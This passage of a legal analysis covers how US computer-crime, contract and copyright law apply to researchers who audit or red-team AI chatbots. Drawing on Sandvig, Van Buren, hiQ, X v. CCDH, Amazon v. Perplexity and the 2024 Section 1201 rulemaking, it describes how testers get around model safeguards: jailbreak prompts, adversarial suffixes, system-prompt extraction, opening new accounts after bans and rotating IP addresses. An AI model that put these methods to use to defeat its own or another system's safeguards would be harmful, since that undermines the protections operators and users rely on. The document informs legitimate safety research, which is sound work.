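Bates concluded in 2018, however, that creating fictitious accounts would violate the CFAA, because an account gave its holder information that other visitors could not see, and the site could set conditions on who opened one. On that reading, creating the invented users in the political audit would also be a crime.

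But Bates ruled that Mislove and Wilson had plausibly claimed First Amendment protection from prosecution for it. He let that claim proceed and dismissed the others. The government would have to show that punishing them served an interest such as preventing digital theft or trespass, without restricting much more speech than necessary. It had produced no evidence of this, and the researchers wanted only what the sites would show to anyone who signed up.

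### The 2020 ruling on public pages and gates

The two sides then gathered evidence, and the government argued that Mislove and Wilson had no concrete plans. But they had obtained funding and a research ethics board's approval, and they named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites they meant to test.

The evidence on whether the law frightened the researchers was mixed. They testified that they did not personally fear prosecution, and they had done similar work before, but Mislove also said that the possibility of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him. Bates did not have to resolve this, because the legal test is whether a credible threat of prosecution exists, whatever the plaintiffs feel. The case therefore does not prove that the CFAA stopped research.

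On March 27, 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia changed his mind about fictitious accounts. He reasoned that the words "without authorization" make sense only where people ordinarily need permission, and much of the internet is open to anyone. Following the Ninth Circuit, he divided the internet into public areas, where nobody needs authorization, and private areas behind what he called a "permission requirement".

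The government wanted that requirement to be minimal. Under its reading, a site could announce on its home page that anyone going further had to agree to its terms, or even to a single term, and a visitor who broke the agreement would be a criminal. Bates held that only an authentication gate counts, an idea he took from the law professor Orin Kerr. An authentication gate makes users show that they are the people with rights to the information. A password can do this, but a box marked "I agree" can't, because it lets in everyone who clicks it.

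The hiring sites required passwords, but Mislove and Wilson would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves, and would pay wherever a site charged for access. Logging in to their own accounts would not bypass the passwords, which exist to keep other people out. The invented names and work histories in the profiles were only a breach of contract.

Bates gave several reasons for refusing to treat terms of service as a gate. The terms are long and dense, they change, and hardly anyone reads them, so they give people poor warning that they are about to commit a crime. Letting them define the offense would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve lasting ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Finally, the narrow reading avoided a difficult constitutional question.

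He reached the same result on "exceeds authorized access". Most courts that had considered consumer websites had found no liability for breaking the terms.

The researchers had asked Bates to rule that the First Amendment protected their plans from the CFAA. Because he had concluded that the CFAA did not apply to those plans, he denied both sides' motions and dismissed the case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained.

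### What *Sandvig* left undecided

The ACLU of DC's case page for *Sandvig v. Barr* calls the result a victory but also "just one judge's opinion". A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and another judge in the same courthouse could read the statute differently. Bates also issued no order barring the government from prosecuting the researchers if it still disagreed with him.

The researchers appealed for that reason. In April 2020, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Van Buren v. United States*, which raised some of the same issues, and the researchers asked the appeals court to wait for that ruling. They dropped the appeal after it came in 2021, so no higher court reviewed Bates's decision.

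The First Amendment question also remains open. In 2018 Bates found the researchers' free speech claim plausible enough to proceed but did not decide it. If another court read the CFAA more broadly, a tester would have to argue the First Amendment point from the beginning.

*Sandvig* also does not protect anyone from a civil suit. Bates acknowledged that agreeing to a site's terms may still affect civil liability under other federal and state laws. He interpreted only the federal provision, and states have their own computer-crime laws.

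The case also left open whether using false or borrowed real-world credentials, such as a business license, would be a crime, a question that matters for AI services. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to pass a check on the job site CareerBuilder, but Bates did not decide the question because both researchers then declared that their future tests would not involve such credentials.

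### The Supreme Court's gates in *Van Buren*

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department's policy allowed him to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA. In June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by a vote of six to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett (docket *No. 19-783*).

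Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether employees commit a crime when they misuse a work computer they have permission to use, and Bates had deliberately stayed out of that dispute. The answer depended on the meaning of "not entitled so to obtain" information. The government read "so" to cover the circumstances in which someone obtains the information, which meant Van Buren was not entitled to look up a license plate for a bribe. Barrett read it as referring back to the computer access the user already had. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's reading would have made criminal liability depend on many kinds of limits, including terms of service.

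Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, liability depends on whether a person can access a computer, or an area within it such as a folder or database, and not on her reasons. An employee who may open a folder doesn't violate the CFAA by reading it for a bad reason, but she does violate it by getting into a folder that is closed to her, even for a good reason. Van Buren didn't violate the CFAA because his login gave him access to the license plate records.

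Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that people's rights over property often depend on the circumstances. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to park it but not take it for a joyride. This is a reasonable account of how people talk about permission, but applying it to the CFAA would make it a crime to use an office computer for something the employer has forbidden, such as private email.

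In footnote 8, Barrett left open whether only technological limits count as a gate or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" do too. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, thought the footnote made no sense, because only a policy had restricted Van Buren. A commentator in Lawfare was also puzzled but thought the footnote could fit with the rest of the opinion.

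One way to reconcile them is to separate two kinds of policy. Van Buren's department let him into the database but restricted his reasons for using it, and the Court held that he did not exceed his authorized access by breaking that restriction. An employer might instead forbid an employee to open a certain folder at all but leave it unlocked. In footnote 8, the Court left open whether opening that folder would be a crime. Kerr had urged the Court to require a technological barrier, and the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Court did not decide whether one is required. Kerr told the magazine that the decision "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot," and he still considered it a victory for the narrow reading.

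The distinction matters for AI testers because terms of service contain both kinds of rule. "Do not use the service for unsolicited safety testing" restricts what a customer does with access she already has. "You may not open an account if we have banned you" looks much more like a denial of access, even though it is only a written rule.

The ACLU of DC treated *Van Buren* as confirming its victory, and listed violating a system's terms among the improper uses that the CFAA no longer covers. That reading is right for most terms, but too broad for terms that bar someone from the system altogether. Bates's opinion still goes further than the Supreme Court's on those terms.

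### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department replaced the 2014 memo that had failed to reassure Bates. Under the new policy, federal prosecutors should not charge someone with exceeding authorized access when the only limit she broke was in a contract or terms of service. For such a charge, the owner must have divided the computer into areas through code or configuration, and the defendant must have entered an area closed to her. The department thus largely answered the question in footnote 8, for its own cases, by looking to technological limits rather than contractual ones.

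When the department announced the policy, it listed conduct that would not by itself justify a federal charge. One example was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what Mislove and Wilson had planned to do. The department had been unwilling to give them that assurance during nearly four years of litigation.

The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

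The word "safety" appears in the condition about how the researcher uses her results, so it does not bring in tests for harmful output. She still has to be looking for a security flaw or vulnerability, which excludes the political audit and probably also a test for bad medical advice. Jailbreaks are a closer case because they get past a safeguard, much as an exploit does. But someone who asks a plain question and receives a dangerous answer has circumvented nothing, and may have found a serious problem that is not a vulnerability. The bug-reporting company HackerOne has since written a separate framework for AI research.

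This doubt matters less for people who test through ordinary accounts. The rule on security research is most useful to someone who would otherwise have committed an offense, for example by getting into another customer's chats to prove that it was possible. An auditor who has only broken the terms of service can rely on the policy's provision about terms, which applies whatever her reasons for breaking them.

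The policy still protects testers only weakly. It guides federal prosecutors, but it gives defendants no rights enforceable in court and doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies. The department can revise it without approval from Congress or a judge, so a tester needs to read the version in force when she runs her study. Bates had made the same objection to the 2014 memo, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that the Constitution "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige".

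### The political audit with one honest account

If the tester opens one account in her own name and asks all her questions through it, describing an invented user in each prompt, she commits no crime under either *Sandvig* or *Van Buren*. She has permission to use the service, logs in with her own password, and reads answers the service generated for her. The version with 34 volunteers, each using an existing account, is equally safe.

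Adding a script doesn't change much, because Bates had concluded in 2018 that a bot is only a tool for someone who already has access. The script becomes riskier if it has to defeat a technical barrier, such as a CAPTCHA. Prosecutors in *Lowson* relied partly on attempts to get around barriers on Ticketmaster's site. A CAPTCHA does not check who the user is, so it may not be an authentication gate, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that argument.

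Neither court considered whether a model's safeguards are themselves a gate, a question raised by red teaming through the same account. A jailbreak does bypass a technical barrier, but on Bates's test this should not be enough, because a filter that blocks a request for a phishing email blocks it for everyone, without checking identity. The filter also doesn't control access to a folder or database, since the phishing email does not exist until the model writes it. A prosecutor would have a much easier case if a prompt extracted another customer's stored conversation, because the tester would be obtaining information from an area closed to her.

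### Several accounts with false details

The tester's preferred design uses about 34 accounts with invented users. Under Bates's first reading, in 2018, those accounts would have violated the statute, and she would have had to rely on an untested constitutional defense. Under his 2020 reading, they are not a violation as long as she creates the passwords herself and pays any fee. *Van Buren* also helps her, although footnote 8 leaves room to argue that a contractual ban on false accounts can make access unauthorized. A prosecutor following the 2022 policy would not make that argument.

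It matters which details are false. Mislove and Wilson had planned to enter invented names or political opinions into forms that anyone can fill in. A borrowed identity document is closer to the business information that Wilson had used on CareerBuilder, and Bates left open whether using that kind of information is a crime.

Payment cards need particular care because Bates named a credit-card requirement among his standard examples of an authentication gate. Mislove and Wilson were safe because they meant to comply with the payment rules. If a tester borrowed friends' cards to get around OpenAI's reported limit on accounts per card, their consent would make this look less like fraud, but she would still be using other people's credentials to get past a technical limit. She would do better to run fewer accounts or use volunteers.

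### A new account after a ban

If the company closes a researcher's accounts halfway through a study and she opens another to finish it, *Sandvig* offers her less help. Mislove and Wilson, the researchers in that case, had the same permission to use the sites as any member of the public, and nobody had revoked it. In his 2020 opinion, Judge Bates quoted a Ninth Circuit decision saying that a person can violate the CFAA once a site's owner has explicitly revoked her permission. He also noted a dispute over whether a company can use a cease-and-desist letter to revoke permission even for public pages, but he declined to resolve it because the researchers had received no such letter.

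*Van Buren* doesn't clearly protect a banned customer either. Schneier pointed out that the decision does not cover former employees who go back into their old employer's systems, since the employer has revoked their access. A prosecutor could compare the banned customer to a former employee because the service has revoked her access too.

She would have some good replies. An employer chooses who gets a login, while an AI company lets almost anyone sign up, and she would have opened her new account the same way as everybody else. The company may have closed her old account without deciding to exclude her. Many bans are automatic and some are mistakes, so she may not know that she has lost permission, and the offense covers only intentional access. She could also argue that, under Bates's test, a sign-up page that doesn't check for banned users isn't authenticating anybody.

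How strong these replies are depends on what the company told her and what she did next. An automated notice that one account is suspended is weak evidence that she may never use the service again. A letter addressed to her by name, telling her to stay away, is much stronger evidence, and the 2022 policy treats such a clear written revocation as ending a person's authorization. Anthropic's rule against returning through another account falls between the two, because it is only a contract term but excludes a person from the service altogether. If the company also blocks her device or card and she disguises herself to get back in, she has bypassed a technical barrier aimed at her in particular.

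A banned tester is no safer using a colleague's account. In 2016, in the second appeal of *United States v. Nosal*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates had used a current employee's login, with that employee's consent, after the company revoked their own access. Testing an AI company's service is a different setting, but a banned tester who borrows a login is closer to the facts of *Nosal* than to those of *Sandvig*.

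A federal prosecution over a second chatbot account still seems unlikely. When Reid Southen returned to Midjourney with a second account, the company banned him again. But no court has ruled on a case like his, so a tester in the same position would be relying on prosecutors not to charge her. The cautious course is to stop, appeal the ban, and get the company's written permission before going back.

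## Civil claims a company can still bring

A company that wants to stop a tester can sue her itself, and it only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Its three main claims are breach of contract, the civil part of the CFAA, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Breach of contract is the easiest to prove, although the company may not get much money. Researchers were worried enough about Section 1201 to ask the government for an exemption in 2024, and the government turned them down largely because they probably didn't need one.

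### Breach of contract and *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a company suing for breach of contract has to prove that it had a contract with the tester, that it met its own obligations or had an excuse for not meeting them, that the tester broke the contract, and that the breach harmed it. The political audit's tester accepted the terms when she signed up, and her script and false names break them. The company would have little trouble proving any of these elements except harm.

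Winning on the CFAA doesn't protect anyone from a contract claim, as the case of the data company hiQ Labs shows. hiQ used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might quit. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in a 2017 letter, and hiQ asked a court to keep LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage, most recently in April 2022, because it doubted that copying public pages could be access "without authorization" under the CFAA.

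The case then went back to the trial judge, Edward Chen, who took up the contract claim. In the fall of 2022 he ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement plainly prohibited scraping (automated copying) and that hiQ had breached the agreement, both by scraping and by having contractors use false identities on the site. He left one of hiQ's defenses for trial, that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and waited too long to object.

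hiQ and LinkedIn settled in December 2022, before trial. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent order against scraping LinkedIn. It also conceded liability under the CFAA, including for its contractors' use of fake accounts to view password-protected pages. That concession is hard to reconcile with *Sandvig*, but a settlement binds only the companies that signed it and sets no precedent.

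The $500,000 is a poor guide to what the political audit's tester might owe, because hiQ built its business on LinkedIn's data and the two sides negotiated the figure. Contract damages normally put the company where it would have been if she had kept her promise. If each answer cost the company two cents of computing, her 2,280 answers cost it about $46, and it may have made a profit on her if she paid for subscriptions. A court could award a token sum even if the company lost nothing.

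An injunction could hurt a researcher more than damages would. A court could order her to stop using the service, which would end the audit before it was finished, and the company might also ask for an order that she delete the answers she had collected. Courts are much more reluctant to forbid her from publishing what she has already found.

### The damages X could not claim from its critics

Any large losses would come from publication. If the tester reports that a chatbot refuses one side's questions more often and business customers then leave, the company could lose millions. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, tried to recover such losses from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech and misinformation on the site.

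X sued CCDH in 2023, accusing it of scraping the site in breach of X's terms and of using someone else's login to get X data from Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media posts. X said advertisers had paused their spending because of the reports, and it asked for tens of millions of dollars. It did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that anything in the reports was false.

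Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) on March 25, 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and he would not let X use a contract claim to recover the money it lost when advertisers reacted to CCDH's reports. He also doubted that CCDH could have foreseen such losses when it accepted X's terms. A company that wants compensation for the effects of published criticism must meet the First Amendment's requirements for such claims, and it can't avoid them by suing over how the critic gathered the data.

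According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the institute had joined the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in urging the court to refuse damages "stemming solely from claimed reputational harm". Breyer also struck the state-law claims, using California's statute against lawsuits aimed at public debate. The statute lets a successful defendant recover its legal fees, which matters a great deal to a small nonprofit that could otherwise go bankrupt even after winning.

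X appealed. The EFF and other groups asked the appeals court in a brief to uphold the dismissal, according to an EFF post by Nayar and a co-author. It is unclear whether the court has ruled, so anyone relying on Breyer's decision should check whether it still stands.

If other judges follow Breyer, a company would gain little by suing over the reputational damage from an accurate audit, even under Anthropic's clause on reputational harms. The company could still close the accounts and sue over costs that the testing itself caused. It could also sue for defamation if the tester's findings were wrong and she had been careless or dishonest about them.

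### The $5,000 loss in a civil CFAA claim

A company suing under the CFAA has to prove the same unauthorized access that a prosecutor would, so the narrow readings of the statute in *Sandvig* and *Van Buren* also help civil defendants. The company also has to show one of several harms listed in the statute, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety. The realistic harm for a chatbot company is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If it wins on that basis, it can recover its economic losses and ask for an injunction. It generally has two years to sue.

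An AI company could apparently reach $5,000 in losses easily, because the statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. An employee whose time costs $150 an hour would reach that amount in 34 hours, and working out who was behind 34 accounts could well take that long. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted staff time spent investigating and responding as a loss.

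The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *Van Buren* by observing that the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. Breyer relied on that observation in the CCDH case. X cited the cost of its internal investigation but did not allege that CCDH altered or deleted any data, and the servers CCDH reached through the borrowed login belonged to Brandwatch.

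The tester's script only sends questions and saves the answers, so the company would have nothing to repair. It could try to count the staff hours as a loss, and a court might accept that. Revenue from customers lost to bad publicity would be harder to claim, because the statute covers lost revenue only when an interruption of service caused it.

### Access after a cease-and-desist letter

The tester faces a much stronger CFAA claim if the company has told her personally to stay away. The leading case is again *Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it logged in to their Facebook accounts and used them to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

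The Ninth Circuit held that Power had not violated the CFAA by breaking Facebook's terms, and that it might reasonably have thought at first that its users' permission was enough. After the letter, it knew it no longer had Facebook's permission. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to fetch jewelry from a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank throws him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back. In 2017 the trial court ordered Power to pay about $80,000 in damages and to stay off Facebook.

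Power was held liable even though its users had consented, so a tester who gets a cease-and-desist letter can't safely continue by logging in to her volunteers' accounts. If she changed her IP address after getting the letter and being blocked, it would look like evidence that she knew she was unwelcome.

### Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a user's own Amazon account. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website, which would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent.

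Amazon won at first. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she reasoned Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorization, whatever the users had allowed. She relied on *Power Ventures*, and according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

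The Ninth Circuit threw out her order on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court decided the user was accessing Amazon's computers, working through their own computer. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't violate the statute, and that on these facts Perplexity was not accessing Amazon either. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI agent. They distinguished *Power Ventures* but did not overrule it. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

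The court's reasoning could help the tester if she runs the political audit by giving each volunteer a browser tool that types in the questions and records the answers on the volunteer's own computer. Under that reasoning, the volunteers are accessing the service, and they have permission because they are using their own accounts. If she collected their passwords and ran everything from her laboratory, her case would be much closer to Power.

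The ruling offers a tester only limited support, because the court confined it to the CFAA, Perplexity's assistant and the evidence before it, and the underlying case continues. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts will examine how much a software provider does behind the scenes, and that a provider who does too much may become the one responsible. He also points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped ticket brokers.

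Users face risks too. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The volunteers in the browser-tool version would therefore still breach OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules on automation, and the company could close their accounts. They deserve to know that before they agree to help a researcher.

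### Section 1201 and digital locks

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, mainly to stop people from breaking the copy protection on films, music and software. The plaintiff has to show that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and that the defendant circumvented it. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires someone to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant copied anything.

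A company suing over circumvention doesn't have to prove a loss. Instead of actual damages, it can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each prompt as a separate act, a red teamer who sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts could face a claim for $200,000 to $2.5 million. A contract claim over the same prompts might be worth a few dollars.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention after a recommendation from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants have to prove that the ban is interfering with lawful uses, or probably will in the next three years. An exemption for security research already existed, but testers doubted that it covered bias or other failures that are not security flaws.

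### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) notes that he also wanted the exemption to cover sharing the findings and techniques. His petition included no draft wording for the exemption, and he did not take part in the hearings.

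Other supporters asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents companies that support security research, wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. HackerOne also backed a broader exemption, as did a group of academics including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, lead author on the 2024 safe harbor paper. John Lynch of the Justice Department, whose affidavit had failed to reassure Judge Bates in *Sandvig*, sent a letter stressing the value of such research.

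The researchers described three obstacles: account requirements, limits on how fast a user can send requests, and safeguards that block certain questions or answers. They said testers got around these by opening new accounts, rotating network addresses and writing jailbreak prompts, and that fear of Section 1201 was deterring people. The Hacking Policy Council (August 2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter supporting Longpre's proposal showed that the concern was widespread.

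No AI developer formally opposed the request. The opponents were an app industry association, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment companies' trade groups. Some objections had little to do with chatbots. For example, the disc organizations worried that a loosely worded exemption would cover any Blu-ray player with AI in it.

The entertainment groups also had a better objection, that the researchers had not identified a digital lock that Section 1201 covered. A lawyer for the groups told the April 2024 hearing that if researchers were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption wouldn't help, because the Copyright Office had no power over contracts. This was a fair point, and Longpre's paper had made a similar one about account suspensions.

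### Testing methods that probably fall outside the statute

In October 2024, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended denying the request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives her reasons for each method.

| Method | Register's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account, including after a ban | Outside Section 1201 | A valid login does not bypass the login system |
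| Waiting longer between requests | Outside | This keeps the user within the limit |
| Rotating network addresses | Probably outside | The block does not control access to a work |
| Jailbreak prompts | Probably outside | The system processes them like other prompts |
| Fine-tuning away a model's safety training | Probably outside | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the training by accident |
| Breaking into the login system | Could be inside | Passwords do control access |

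Perlmutter followed most of the district courts that had considered whether using a working password without permission is circumvention. They had held that it is not. She added that her finding that the practice falls outside this statute did not mean she approved of it.

Rate limits don't fit the statute's definition of an access control, because they require the user to wait before sending more requests rather than to supply something, such as a password. Perlmutter noted that OpenAI's documentation explained how to handle rate-limit errors by waiting longer before each retry, and included sample code. She had little evidence about rotating IP addresses, but she cited a court that had rejected a claim over a site's blocks on traffic from certain internet providers, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

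Her reasoning on jailbreaks matters most to red teamers. In her view, a jailbreak defeats the purpose of a safeguard but leaves the safeguard running as before. She divided safeguards into filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. None of these requires the user to enter a key, and a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through them. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters failed on phishing-related content 60% of the time even without an attack.

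She found the adversarial suffix, a string of apparently random text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse, the hardest case. She considered it the closest of the jailbreaks to traditional circumvention, but thought it might not disable the model's training any more than a clever question does.

The political audit looks safe under this analysis. It may break a contract, but it doesn't break a digital lock.

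### Why the Register recommended no exemption

Perlmutter called the research valuable and concluded that, if it raised a copyright question at all, all four factors of fair use (the main defense to copyright infringement) would favor the researchers. She turned them down because they had to show that they could do the work if it weren't for Section 1201, and she found that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services.

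The researchers' best examples did not show that fear of a copyright suit had deterred testing. *MasterKey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions, but it did not mention fear of a copyright suit. Midjourney had repeatedly banned Reid Southen, but nothing in the record showed that it had threatened him under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The record also included several published studies whose researchers had jailbroken ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots without apparent trouble.

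The successful studies don't prove that nobody was deterred, because people who never start a project publish nothing. Perlmutter accepted that researchers did not need to show an actual threat of litigation. But she doubted that a Section 1201 claim would succeed, and without an example of an abandoned project, she would not assume that the statute was deterring people.

She also worried that if the government formally exempted jailbreak research, a company might argue that every jailbreak outside the exemption was illegal, though most of those are probably legal. That concern is reasonable, particularly for testers whose work would have fallen just outside the exemption's wording.

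The Register's reading helps testers and may persuade a judge, but it isn't binding, and a company can still sue. An exemption would have given testers who met its conditions a defense against a circumvention claim. Neither the reading nor an exemption would affect a company's right to close an account or sue for breach of contract.

### What the recommendation left open

Unlike Perlmutter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported one in a September 2024 letter, NTIA (2024). It agreed with her that new accounts and rate limits were outside the statute, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, was circumvention because the developer had trained the model not to reveal the text.

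It is more plausible to treat a system prompt as a copyrighted work behind an access control than to treat a phishing email written on request that way, because the system prompt exists before anyone asks for it and a long one could be original enough for copyright. Perlmutter did not accept the argument, but no court had settled it, so a red teamer could reasonably treat system prompts as riskier than other targets.

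Perlmutter also left undecided whether copyright protects AI models and whether a customer who chats with one "accesses" it in the legal sense. If the answer to either question is no, a Section 1201 claim over the model itself fails. But the filters and the user interface are ordinary computer programs, and she thought copyright probably protected at least some of them.

As a fallback, NTIA had asked the Register of Copyrights to read the existing security research exemption as covering some tests for bias and other harmful output. She declined, partly because nobody had formally requested that change. That reading might not have helped much anyway, because the exemption covers devices the researcher lawfully acquired or systems whose owner gave permission, and someone testing ChatGPT without permission is using neither.

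She limited her analysis to online services because the researchers had given her no examples of problems with AI built into devices. Breaking encryption on a household robot to test its model would raise a different question, since it is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1998. The security exemption might cover that testing if the tester was looking for a security flaw.

Perlmutter invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next rulemaking, which is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped the proposals into ten classes. First-round comments are due on December 7, and any exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names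 six of the classes, including video games, captioning and smart TVs. None of the six concerns tests of AI services, though one or more of the other four might. The article also reports that the Office plans to renew the security exemption in its current form.

If nobody filed a petition on AI research by the August deadline, researchers will probably have to wait for the next round. In the meantime, it would help them to collect specific cases, such as an email in which a university lawyer stopped a jailbreak study because of Section 1201. The 2024 request failed because it lacked that kind of evidence.

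### OpenAI's hacking allegation against *The New York Times*

The researchers cited an instance of an AI company describing prompting as hacking. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. On February 26, 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case, alleging that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

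OpenAI said someone had made tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. The *Times* replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. Typing unusual prompts into one's own account would probably violate neither the CFAA, as Bates read it, nor Section 1201, as Perlmutter read it.

OpenAI made the allegation in its own defense. If only an elaborate attack could make the model reproduce articles, the examples would be weak evidence that ordinary customers were getting the newspaper for free. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss claims against it, not to award it damages from the *Times* or whoever wrote the prompts.

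Despite OpenAI's hacking allegation, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not need to decide whether the *Times* had hacked anything. Perlmutter called the hacking allegation vague and found no clear link to Section 1201.

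It is still a useful warning about how a company may describe a tester's methods when her results become evidence against the company. She should keep every prompt, including those that failed. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, readers need to know that rate, and she is better off reporting it herself than having the company's lawyers reveal it.

No AI developer appears to have sued a good-faith evaluator for testing its model. In October 2024, Perlmutter likewise found no indication that the owners of AI services had used Section 1201 to deter this kind of research. The closest case is X's suit against CCDH, which concerned research on a social network. Court records can miss legal threats, however, because a company can send a letter privately and a student who receives one may drop the project before any suit is filed.

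## The 2024 proposal for a promise not to sue

Most legal claims a company could bring against a tester are weak or worth little money, but the cost of defending herself can ruin a student even if she wins. A company can remove much of that risk by promising in advance not to sue people who test its service responsibly. Software companies had been making such promises for years before anyone asked AI developers for one.

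### Safe harbors in software security

Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's website has often had to exploit it, at least slightly, to confirm it exists. Reporting the flaw then means admitting to something the company could sue over. NTIA surveyed 414 security researchers in 2015, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

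The legal scholar Amit Elazari quoted that survey in slides for a USENIX security conference. She had also looked at 77 policies on HackerOne as of January 2016 and found that only 17 contained a promise not to take legal action. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) warned that the terms of some bounties left hackers with the legal risk instead of authorizing their work, so a company could invite people to look for flaws and keep the right to sue them for it.

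In July 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice published a framework that advised companies to describe clearly what outsiders may do, which makes those outsiders much less likely to violate the CFAA.

Dropbox went further in March 2018, when Evans (2018) announced in *Protecting Security Researchers* that the company would not sue over research that followed its disclosure policy, would treat that research as authorized under the CFAA, and would not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If someone else sued, Dropbox would make clear that the researcher had followed its rules. CyberScoop credits Elazari with persuading the company to add the copyright promise. Dropbox let anyone copy the text. *Safe Harbor*, a free template from the disclose.io project, contains similar promises and adds a limited waiver of any terms of service that would interfere with the research.

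### The Knight Institute's 2022 proposal for social media

Researchers who study social media have a different problem, because they usually look for discrimination or misinformation rather than security holes. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and open research accounts for investigations in the public interest. Facebook considered the request for months and refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones.

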